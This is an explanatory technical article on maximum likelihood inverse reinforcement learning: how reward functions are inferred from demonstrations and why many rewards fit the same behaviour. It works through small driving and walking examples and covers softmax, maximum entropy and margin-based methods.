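# Maximum likelihood imitation learning and the assumptions that narrow the possible reward functions

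## Learning what someone wants from what they do

Maximum likelihood imitation learning is a method for working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. A learner, usually a computer program, compares many candidate reward functions, which are rules that give each action in each situation a number for how good it is. The learner then picks the candidate under which the recorded behaviour would have been most probable. Researchers call the general problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

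The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. According to *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014), the same paper also sketched a maximum likelihood solution, which was to write the probability of the observed behaviour as a function of the reward's parameters, then adjust the parameters to raise that probability. Economists had started on much the same problem earlier. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, traces the economists' version to Rust's 1987 work on inferring preferences from sequences of choices. The two groups worked separately for years and arrived at similar mathematics.

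### The parts of a decision problem

Both fields study a demonstrator, the person or system whose recorded behaviour the learner has. They model the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which has five parts. A drive home can illustrate them.

- A **state** $s$ describes the current situation. For a driver it might include the car's speed, its lane, the fuel left and the positions of nearby cars. It has to be complete enough that nothing earlier matters for what happens next (this is what "Markov" refers to).
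- An **action** $a$ is something the driver can do in that state, such as braking or steering left.
- The **transition probabilities** $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state $s'$. On a dry, empty road, steering left puts the car in the left lane. On ice there is some chance that it carries straight on.
- The **reward function** $r(s,a)$ gives a number to each action in each state. Negative numbers are costs.
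- The **discount factor** $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It describes how the driver behaves, whereas the reward function describes what the driver is after. What links the two is the notion of value. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the driver can expect from there on:

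$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The action value, which the literature writes as $Q$, is the same quantity for a driver who takes a particular action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Every optimal policy has the same action values, $Q^*$, and an agent acts optimally by choosing an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

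Suppose a driver reaches a junction on an icy day. The main road is slow and has a reward of −3. The lane is quicker, with a reward of −1, but three times in ten the car gets stuck there. Being home has a value of 10 and being stuck has a value of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the main road has an action value of $-3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 6$, and the lane has $-1 + 0.9 \times (0.7 \times 10) = 5.3$. The main road is the better choice even though its immediate reward is worse. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 instead, for a driver who cares less about what comes later, the main road drops to 2 and the lane to 2.5, so the lane is better. The best route changes even though the rewards stay the same, so inferring rewards from routes requires knowing or assuming $\gamma$.

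A demonstration is a sequence of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them, $(s_0,a_0), (s_1,a_1), \ldots$, without the rewards. In the usual set-up, the learner has some demonstrations and knows every part of the decision process except the reward function $r$.

### Copying the behaviour or recovering the reward

One might use demonstrations either to reproduce the behaviour or to learn the reward function so that it can be applied in a new setting.

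*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of machine learning for control systems, divides imitation learning into behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of states and actions, treating the demonstrator's action as the correct answer in each state. Rawat and Rust point out that this requires no assumption that the demonstrator chose well. Behaviour cloning is enough for many purposes. For example, engineers use it to train a neural network to copy a controller that is accurate but slow because it recalculates a plan at every step. The copy runs much faster and will face much the same situations as the original.

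Copying a person's actions can fail when the situation differs from those demonstrated. Vroman describes an early project from 1992, in which Claude Sammut and colleagues recorded people flying a simulated aeroplane and turned the recordings into decision trees that could take off, level out and turn. Each pilot had a different style, so each got a separate autopilot. Vroman objects that such methods do not generalise to parts of the state space that nobody demonstrated. That is a little strong, since a fitted policy can often fill the gaps between similar situations. But the demonstrations give it no basis for choosing correctly when a change in the world alters which action is right.

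Economists face this problem when they study taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars more heavily than almost any other country, and the rate has varied little, so there is no record of what Danes buy under a lower tax for a model to copy. Rawat and Rust use this case to explain why estimating preferences is useful. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred what car buyers wanted from their choices under the existing tax, then computed what the same buyers would do under other rates. They found that Denmark could cut the tax on new cars and raise the tax on petrol in a way that would increase revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off.

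The same reasoning motivates IRL in computer science. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, two pioneers of the field, claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Alexander, 2018, *Learning from humans*, The Gradient). For example, someone who knows that a driver wants to get home quickly and safely can work out a good route in a town where that driver has never been.

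Some methods fall between the two aims. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) infer a reward function only as a step towards a policy. They show that the policy performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward function, even if the learner never recovers that function. This may be the better choice for anyone who only wants the task done in the same environment.

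Recovering the reward matters for AI systems that are supposed to pursue what people want, because writing one by hand is hard. Vroman gives the example of a robot that has to clean a garage. A person doing the job trades off time, effort, thoroughness and how much dust they swallow, and would struggle to put numbers on them. Simple hand-written rewards go wrong. A robot that earns a point for each bit of dirt it picks up does best by dropping the dirt and picking it up again. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the difficulty grows as AI systems take on more complex tasks. People can often show what they want without being able to specify it, and AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the most ambitious version of the idea, which is to learn a representation of human preferences from raw observations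 of human behaviour.

Nobody has done anything that broad, but IRL works at scale on narrower problems. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where a team inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The reward function had 360 million parameters and captured trade-offs between factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Using it to recommend routes improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

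### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function, even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake and the learner can watch forever. Any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

The most extreme member of that set is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Under it, every policy has a value of zero in every state, so all policies are optimal. Whatever the driver does at the junction, one consistent explanation is that the driver doesn't care about anything. The same is true of any constant reward. If every action in every state has reward $c$ and the process never ends, every policy has the value $c/(1-\gamma)$, so all policies are again optimal.

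Rescaling the rewards causes a milder version of the same problem. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number $k$ multiplies every value by $k$. In the example above, taking $k = 100$ turns the action values of 6 and 5.3 into 600 and 530. The main road is still the better choice, so an optimal driver behaves the same way, and watching the driver can't reveal which set of numbers is the real one. Ng and Russell encountered this problem when they looked for a reward function that made the observed policy outperform other policies by as wide a margin as possible. As Alexander explains, they had to limit the size of the rewards, because otherwise scaling them up could make the margin arbitrarily wide.

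Throwing out constant rewards and fixing a scale does not remove all the ambiguity. Two reward functions can both fit everything the learner has seen and still imply different actions next. For example, the driver with $\gamma = 0.9$ takes the main road. Under the rewards above, this is because the lane is risky. Another explanation is that the driver likes the main road, so that taking it has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0. Both reward functions make the main road optimal. Now suppose the council grits the lane, and cars no longer get stuck there. Under the original rewards, the lane's action value rises to $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, against 6 for the main road, so the driver should switch to the lane. Under the alternative rewards, the driver should stay on the main road.

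Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, take this as their starting point. They call the collection of reward functions that explain the behaviour the feasible set, and note that its members may lead to different policies in a new setting, so that something besides the demonstrations has to decide between them. This cuts against the main selling point of IRL. Rewards transfer better than policies if one has found the right reward, and the wrong one can transfer very badly. Someone who only wants to copy the driver on the same icy roads can mostly ignore the ambiguity, as either explanation gives the right route. (The zero reward is no use even for that, because it permits every route.)

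How many reward functions remain possible depends on how one assumes the demonstrator chooses actions based on rewards. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the all-zero reward to show why the problem is ill-posed, which is fair if the demonstrator always acts optimally. But *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that such examples give people the wrong impression that rewards are unidentifiable in every model. If the driver's choices are partly random, with better actions more probable, then a driver who doesn't care should take the lane about as often as the main road. A hundred evenings on the main road would then be strong evidence against the zero reward.

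### Likelihood, with a coin

Statements like "strong evidence against" need a measure behind them, and the usual one is likelihood. Take a coin that may be bent, and let $\theta$ be its unknown probability of landing heads. Someone tosses it ten times and gets seven heads and three tails. If the tosses don't affect one another, the probability of that exact sequence is

$$L(\theta) = \theta^7 (1-\theta)^3$$

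This comes to about 0.00098 for a fair coin ($\theta = 0.5$), about 0.0022 for $\theta = 0.7$, and about 0.0005 for $\theta = 0.9$. These numbers are the likelihoods of the three values of $\theta$. All are tiny because any particular sequence of ten tosses is improbable, so only their relative sizes matter. The data are about 2.3 times as probable under $\theta = 0.7$ as under a fair coin.

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the value of $\theta$ that makes $L(\theta)$ as large as possible. In practice people maximise the logarithm, which has its peak in the same place and turns the product into a sum:

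$$\log L(\theta) = 7 \log \theta + 3 \log (1-\theta)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $7/\theta = 3/(1-\theta)$, and so $\theta = 0.7$, the share of heads in the data.

The likelihood of a value of $\theta$ is the probability of the data if $\theta$ has that value, not the probability that $\theta$ has that value. Likelihoods of different values of $\theta$ don't add up to 1 (the area under this particular curve is 1/1320). To work out how probable it is that the coin is bent, one would also need to know how common bent coins are. Two values of $\theta$ can also tie for the maximum likelihood, in which case the method doesn't determine which one is right. This happens very often with reward functions.

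### Ten journeys

A walker goes from a gate to a village on ten mornings. Two paths lead there, a dry one around the edge of a field and a muddy one straight across it. The walker takes the dry path eight times and the muddy path twice. As far as anyone can tell, the weather, the paths and the walker's errand are the same every morning.

In this decision process, the walker has a choice in only one state, the gate, where the two actions are dry and muddy. Both lead to the village, where the journey ends and no further reward follows. The action value of each path is therefore its reward, and the only unknowns are $r(\text{dry})$ and $r(\text{muddy})$.

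Behaviour cloning treats the walker's choices like coin tosses. It estimates the probability of taking the dry path as 0.8, the value that makes the ten journeys most probable, so a copy of the walker should take the dry path four times in five. That estimate doesn't predict what the walker would do if the farmer laid boards across the mud. Predicting that requires the rewards, and the coin calculation doesn't carry over to them directly. $\theta$ was itself a probability, but the probability of the ten journeys can't be calculated from a pair of rewards without assuming a rule for how this walker turns rewards into choices. The walker probably prefers the dry path, but without such a rule it is unclear how strong the preference is or why the walker took the muddy path twice.

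## What it means for a reward function to be likely

What the walker's record lacks is a demonstrator model, a rule that turns a reward function $r$ into a policy $\pi_r$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a behavioural model and point out that no IRL algorithm can do without one. Given such a rule, the likelihood of a reward function is the probability that its policy gives to the actions on record:

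$$L(r) = \prod_i \prod_t \pi_r(a_{it} \mid s_{it}), \qquad \log L(r) = \sum_i \sum_t \log \pi_r(a_{it} \mid s_{it})$$

Here $i$ indexes the demonstrations and $t$ indexes the steps within each. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same sum to study payment fraud.

The probability of a whole demonstration also includes the probabilities of its starting state and of every transition. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write these factors out and then set them aside, because they are the same for every candidate reward function. For example, how slippery the ice is at a junction does not depend on what the driver wants. Multiplying the remaining factors, which are the probabilities of the individual choices, is valid only if the state contains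 everything that links one choice to the next. This condition fails if a walker cuts across the mud every day for a week because he overslept, and the state leaves out the oversleeping.

Some papers use a discounted version. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025), for example, multiplies the log probability of the action at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the tenth action has about 0.39 times the weight of the first. Gleave and Toyer note that the result is no longer a proper probability.

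For example, the probability of the ten journeys under the candidate rewards $r(\text{dry}) = 1$ and $r(\text{muddy}) = 0$ depends on the demonstrator model.

- If the walker always takes the better path, the probability is zero, because of the two muddy mornings. Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy.
- If the walker slips and takes the worse path one morning in ten, it is $0.9^8 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.0043$.
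- If the walker follows the softmax (or Boltzmann) model, it is about 0.0059.

The softmax model makes better actions more probable without ruling out worse ones:

$$\pi_r(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly choices favor higher-value options. The figure above uses $\beta = 1$, which gives the dry path a probability of 0.73. Doubling both rewards does not change the likelihood under the first two models. Under softmax it lowers the likelihood to 0.0051, because a walker who disliked the mud that much would probably have crossed it only once.

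### The argument for the most likely reward function

The case for believing that the most likely reward function is the demonstrator's own rests on four premises.

1. The demonstrator model is right.
2. The demonstrator's reward function is in the reward class, the set of candidates that the learner considers.
3. Only one candidate reaches the maximum.
4. There are enough data.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a form of the log likelihood that Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) derive in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of the recorded steps that start in state $s$, and $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ the share of those on which the demonstrator took action $a$. Then the average log likelihood per step is

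$$\sum_s \mu(s) \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s) \log \pi_r(a \mid s)$$

This is largest when $\pi_r$ equals $\hat\pi$ in every visited state, just as the coin's likelihood was largest at the observed share of heads. With unlimited data, $\hat\pi$ is the demonstrator's actual policy. The first two premises guarantee that the demonstrator's reward function is a candidate and produces exactly that policy. It therefore reaches the maximum, and by the third premise no other candidate does.

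Real data are limited, so the estimate also needs to converge to the right answer as data accumulate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) cites the standard result that maximum likelihood estimates do this under mild regularity conditions, provided the parameters are identifiable. With only ten journeys, the estimate can be far off. A walker who takes the dry path 60% of the time in the long run will take it on eight or more mornings out of ten about one time in six. Under softmax with $\beta = 1$, that walker's rewards differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, but the estimated difference from eight dry-path mornings out of ten is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$.

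More journeys would shrink this error, but they wouldn't make the other premises true. If the demonstrator model is wrong, or the right reward function isn't in the class, even unlimited data lead to the candidate whose policy comes closest to the observed behaviour, and that candidate may be nothing like what the demonstrator wants. Skalse and Abate think no demonstrator model is exactly right for people, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The data must also cover enough states, since a state that nobody visited contributes no factor to the product. Vroman objects on these grounds to methods that give each state its own free reward, because they estimate rewards badly in states the demonstrator hasn't visited.

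The third premise matters to someone who wants to know what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, but not to someone who only wants to copy the demonstrator's behavior in the same environment. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), a recent maximum likelihood method, lists both a softmax demonstrator and an identifiable reward function among its assumptions. Stating these assumptions is good practice, but the model and the reward class determine whether the maximum is unique. With no restriction on the reward function, the maximum is not unique.

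### A reward function that contains only the policy

Suppose the demonstrator follows the softmax model with $\beta = 1$, and suppose the learner may choose any reward function whatever. The version of the model that most recent work uses replaces ordinary values with "soft" ones, which build the demonstrator's future randomness into the value of each state:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

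The policy is then $\pi_r(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$. Now take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some chance, and use its logarithm as the reward function:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

If $V(s) = 0$ in every state, the future term in $Q$ vanishes, which leaves $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The first equation then gives $V(s) = \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0$, which is consistent with the assumption. For $\gamma$ below 1 these equations have only one solution, so this must be it. The resulting policy is $e^{\log \pi(a \mid s) - 0} = \pi(a \mid s)$, the same as the original policy.

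This proof appears in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), and Rawat and Rust call the result the trivial estimator. It works for any behaviour, transition probabilities and discount factor. No reward function can have a higher likelihood than one whose policy matches the observed frequencies, so the logarithm of those frequencies always maximises the likelihood. Unrestricted maximum likelihood over reward functions is therefore equivalent to behaviour cloning.

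On the ten journeys, the log-policy rewards are $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ for the dry path and $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ for the muddy one. Their exponentials are 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1, so the soft value at the gate is zero and the model has the walker on the dry path 80% of the time. The likelihood is $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.0067$, the same as for the cloned policy. (Had the walker never taken the muddy path, its reward would be the logarithm of zero. No finite reward function would reach the maximum, and the estimate would run off towards minus infinity.)

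The trick also works if the demonstrator applies softmax to the ordinary optimal values $Q^*$ instead of soft values. One can set $Q^*(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$ and use the definition of $Q^*$ to solve for a reward function that produces it. That reward function has a more complicated formula, but it also fits perfectly.

A reward function that fits observed behaviour perfectly can still predict badly when the environment changes. If the driver at the icy junction follows a softmax policy with $\beta = 1$, the action values of 6 and 5.3 put the driver on the main road about 67% of the time, so the log-policy rewards are −0.40 for the main road and −1.10 for the lane. If the council then grits the lane, its value under the original rewards rises to 8, and the driver's use of the main road should fall to about 12%. Under the log-policy rewards it stays at 67%, because every state has a value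 of zero and so where the lane leads makes no difference. Rawat and Rust show that, in general, the log-policy reward equals the true reward, plus the discounted value of what comes next, minus the value of the current state. The log-policy rewards in this example therefore still include values from when the lane was icy.

The log-policy reward is still as good as the true one for comparing policies in an unchanged environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under both rewards. Before the gritting, for example, always taking the main road is worth 0.7 more than always taking the lane under either reward.

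Some researchers use the log-policy reward on purpose. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) clone a policy, then use the logarithm of the ratio between the cloned policy and a default policy as the reward. The cloned policy is already optimal for this reward, but training on it can still help because cloned policies make small errors that carry them into states the demonstrator never visited, where the copy is unreliable. Watson and colleagues design their policy to fall back on the default in such states, which makes the reward there zero. Demonstrated actions earn a positive reward and other actions in the same states a negative one, so further practice can teach the policy to return to states the demonstrator visited. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) scales the method up to fine-tune much larger cloned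 policies. The improvement comes from the practice and from the designed behaviour in unfamiliar states, neither of which is in the demonstrations.

Methods that infer preferences have to limit the reward function. In Vroman's example, a demonstrator takes one path across a five-by-five grid, from a start square to a goal, and avoids some puddles. The reward function has only three adjustable numbers, for ground, puddle and goal. The best-fitting values rank the goal highest and puddles below ground, and give the path a probability of 0.17. An unrestricted reward function could bring that probability arbitrarily close to 1 by penalising every move the demonstrator didn't make, but it wouldn't show whether the demonstrator wanted to avoid puddles.

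### Other rules for choosing a reward function

Maximum likelihood is one of several rules for choosing among the many reward functions that fit. Ng and Russell's rule, which chooses the rewards that give the demonstrated policy the widest margin over other policies, works badly for the walker. No rewards make an 80–20 mix of the dry and muddy paths better than always taking the better path, so the best achievable margin is zero, and only equal rewards achieve it. If the learner instead treats the muddy mornings as slips and limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the rule gives 1 to the dry path and −1 to the muddy one, exactly as it would if the walker had taken the dry path on all ten mornings. Rawat and Rust report a similar objection from Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who developed the maximum entropy approach: margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than the alternatives,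 but real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal.

Bayesian methods use the likelihood to assign a probability to each reward function instead of choosing one. They multiply the likelihood by a prior, which is the probability of each reward function before seeing the data, to get a posterior, which is its probability afterwards. Suppose the learner initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible for the walker's chance of taking the dry path. After the ten journeys, the probability that the walker prefers the dry path is 97%, and the difference between the two rewards has a 95% chance of lying between −0.07 and 2.75. These results are more informative than the single estimate of 1.39 because they show how uncertain it is after only ten journeys. The drawback is the amount of computation required. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated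 Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

The maximum entropy rule starts from features, which are measurable properties of what happens, such as the number of muddy crossings. It considers every policy that produces the same expected feature totals as the demonstrations, and among these it picks the most random. The measure of randomness is the causal entropy:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

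Suppose there is a second dry path. The walker crosses the mud on two mornings in ten, as before, and takes the first dry path on the other eight. If mud is the only feature, a matching policy must cross it 20% of the time but can divide the other 80% between the dry paths in any way. Maximum entropy gives each dry path 40%, even though the walker never used the second.

Maximum likelihood gives the same answer if the reward function is a single weight on mud. The most likely weight is $-\ln 2 \approx -0.69$, which again puts 20% on the mud and 40% on each dry path. Gleave and Toyer prove that maximum likelihood and maximum entropy agree when the reward function is a weighted sum of features. The slope of the log likelihood is then the demonstrated feature totals minus the predicted ones, so it reaches zero where the totals match. (Their proof uses the discounted likelihood and assumes that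 there are enough data to reflect the true transition probabilities.) In this case the two methods differ only in their justification. Maximum likelihood assumes that the demonstrator follows the softmax model, while maximum entropy derives that model by assuming as little as possible beyond the feature totals. The entropy argument no longer applies to rewards that aren't weighted sums, although the method still appears to work well in practice.

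### What decides when the likelihood has a flat top

Under softmax with $\beta = 1$, the likelihood of the ten original journeys depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so every pair that differs by 1.39 maximizes it. In longer decision problems, reward functions can tie in more ways, because the likelihood also stays the same under any potential shaping, which changes the reward function using a number assigned to each state.

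A program will still return one answer, so something other than the data must determine which one, and that may be the starting point. Many programs maximize the likelihood by gradient ascent, which adjusts the rewards in small steps in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. On the walker's data, each step raises one reward by as much as it lowers the other, so their sum never changes. The program ends at 0.69 and −0.69 if it starts from 0 and 0, but at 3.69 and 2.31 if it starts from 5 and 1. Vroman's algorithm starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can return different reward functions when many reward functions share the maximum likelihood.

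A regulariser, which is a penalty on large rewards, removes the dependence on the starting point. If the penalty is the sum of the squared rewards, it centres them on zero and shrinks the gap between them to less than 1.39. A Bayesian prior that favours small rewards has the same effect on the peak of the posterior. In directions where the likelihood is flat, more data won't reduce the prior's influence.

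Hard constraints can worsen the fit as well as break ties. Ratia and colleagues require the reward weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. If the walker's two rewards must satisfy this constraint and $\beta$ stays at 1, the best pair is 1 for the dry path and 0 for the muddy one. These are the rewards from the start of this section, and their likelihood is 0.0059, compared with 0.0067 without the constraint. The learner can restore the better fit only by raising $\beta$ to 1.39.

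The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* requires the user to state a condition on the reward function, such as a known reward for one action in every state. It first clones the demonstrator's policy, then finds the one reward function that both produces this policy and satisfies the condition. For instance, setting the muddy path's reward to zero makes the dry path's reward 1.39. The method uses the demonstrator's choices only to clone the policy, so the user has to justify the condition on other grounds.

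## Assuming the demonstrator is perfectly optimal

Ng and Russell began with the strictest demonstrator model, in which the demonstrator never takes an action when a better one is available. In symbols, $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$ only if $Q^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$. When several actions tie for best, the demonstrator may choose among them in any way, so the reward does not fully determine the policy or the likelihood of the demonstrations.

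The assumption is attractive because it turns observed behaviour into linear inequalities, which standard software can solve quickly and exactly. The reward functions that satisfy all of these inequalities make up the feasible reward set.

### The inequalities

Take a problem with finitely many states, where the reward depends only on the state. Suppose the learner knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the demonstrator's action in every state. Relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's choice has the same name, $a^*$, everywhere. Ng and Russell proved that the demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when

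$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

Here $r$ is a column vector with one reward for each state, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Row $s$ of the matrix $P_a$ gives the probability of each next state after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The inequality applies row by row, so there is one condition for each state and each action that the demonstrator did not choose there.

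*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) derives the formula step by step. It is easiest to read from right to left. The values of the states under the demonstrator's policy satisfy $V = r + \gamma P_{a^*} V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r$. The inverse matrix equals $I + \gamma P_{a^*} + \gamma^2 P_{a^*}^2 + \ldots$, so its entries are the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state. Multiplying those visits by the rewards gives the values. Multiplying the values by $P_{a^*} - P_a$ then gives the difference between the expected value of the next state after $a^*$ and after $a$. The current state's reward drops out because the demonstrator receives it either way. If no single change of action would help in any state, the whole policy is optimal.

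A stripped-down version of the icy drive has three states: the junction, home and stuck. Home and stuck last for ever. The main road always leads home, and the lane leads home seven times in ten. The driver takes the main road, and $\gamma = 0.9$. With the states in that order,

$$P_{\text{main}} - P_{\text{lane}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.3 & -0.3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.9\,P_{\text{main}})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

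Multiplying these out leaves one condition, $3\,r(\text{home}) - 3\,r(\text{stuck}) \ge 0$. The driver's choice therefore shows that being home is at least as good as being stuck, but gives no information about how much better it is or about the reward at the junction.

In general, each inequality cuts the space of reward functions in half along a flat surface through zero, and the feasible set is what remains after all the cuts. The zero reward lies on every one of these surfaces, so no observation can rule it out. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) explains that a better algorithm wouldn't help, because someone with a reward of zero may behave in any way, including exactly like a driver who hates being stuck. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference would therefore wrongly judge that driver to be indifferent.

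If rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, there is a recipe for writing down every member of the set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it for problems with a fixed number of steps. The discounted version is

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - C(s,a)$$

Any choice of a value $V(s)$ for each state and a penalty $C(s,a)$ for each action in each state gives a reward function under which the demonstrator is optimal, as long as $C(s,a)$ is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and non-negative for the rest. Every such reward function comes from some choice of $V$ and $C$.

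For the original icy junction, suppose the values are 6 for the junction, 10 for home and 0 for stuck, and the lane's penalty is 0.7. These numbers reproduce the rewards of −3 for the main road and −1 for the lane. Setting the junction's value to 1, the other values to 0 and the lane's penalty to 1 gives the rival explanation, in which the driver simply likes the main road.

The recipe depends only on which actions the demonstrator takes, and Metelli and colleagues note that the frequency of each action doesn't matter. A walker who takes the muddy path on two mornings out of ten has the same feasible set of reward functions as one who takes it on five out of ten.

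### What happens to the likelihood

If the walker is perfectly optimal, reward functions fall into three kinds: those that favour the dry path, those that favour the muddy one, and those that make the two equal. If the rewards are equal, the probability of the journeys depends on how the walker breaks ties. The learner can assume the walker takes each path half the time, or it can use the probability that best fits the journeys.

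| Candidate rewards | 8 dry, 2 muddy | 10 dry |
|---|---|---|
| Dry path better | 0 | 1 |
| Muddy path better | 0 | 0 |
| Equal, ties broken evenly | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| Equal, tie-breaking free | up to 0.0067 | up to 1 |

With eight dry mornings and two muddy ones, the maximum likelihood estimate gives equal rewards, so the learner infers that the walker doesn't care about mud. Fitting the tie-breaking probability instead of fixing it at 0.5 raises the likelihood from $0.5^{10}$ to $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2$, the same as for behaviour cloning. But the improvement comes entirely from the tie-breaking probability, which gives no information about what the walker wants.

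When the walker has taken the dry route on all ten mornings, whether the data count against the zero reward depends on how we assume the walker breaks ties. If ties break evenly, an indifferent walker would produce this record about once in 1,024 tries, so the data are strong evidence against indifference. If the walker can break ties in any way, an indifferent walker might always take the dry route, and the zero reward fits as well as any other.

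The assumption that the demonstrator breaks ties evenly is more useful here, but although it rules out exact indifference, it doesn't rule out near-indifference. A reward difference of one millionth in favour of the dry path has a likelihood of 1, and so does a difference of a thousand.

Rawat and Rust point out that policies estimated from real data are nearly always mixed, like the walker's, whereas an optimal policy almost always picks a single action in each state because exact ties are rare. Economists reconcile the two by supposing that the demonstrator sees something the researcher doesn't. For example, the walker might cross the mud only on mornings when he is wearing boots. He would then be optimal every day but look random to a researcher who didn't know about the boots. Making this idea precise leads to the Boltzmann model.

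### Margin rules and what one mistake does to them

Suppose the demonstrations do fit perfect optimality. A learner that needs a single reward function must still pick one from the feasible set, and the likelihood won't help, since every reward that makes the demonstrated actions uniquely best has a likelihood of 1. Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule is one way to do it. In the notation above, the learner chooses $r$ to maximise

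$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a^*} \big[(P_{a^*} - P_a)V\big](s) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |r(s)|$$

subject to the feasibility inequalities and to a limit on the size of each reward. The first sum adds up, over all states, the gap between the demonstrated action and its closest rival. The second is a penalty that pushes rewards to exactly zero unless they help to explain the behaviour.

In the three-state drive with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the first sum is $3\,r(\text{home}) - 3\,r(\text{stuck})$. If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is below 3, the best choice is 1 for home, −1 for stuck and 0 for the junction, but if it is above 3, the best choice is zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has such a threshold, and recommend setting $\lambda$ just below it to get the simplest reward function that isn't trivial. They tried the method on a 16-by-16 grid where one move in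 ten goes in a random direction, and it took 1.65 seconds. The recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones (1 would mean identical up to scale), and the optimal action matched in 94% of squares. However, they gave the program the demonstrator's optimal action in all 256 squares, which is far more than a handful of journeys would supply.

A learner can also define the margin against behaviour known to be bad. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) describes a method that picks the feasible reward with the largest gap between the demonstrator and a known suboptimal policy. A constant reward makes this gap zero, so the method excludes it whenever a better choice exists. In the paper's experiments, a few suboptimal trajectories were enough.

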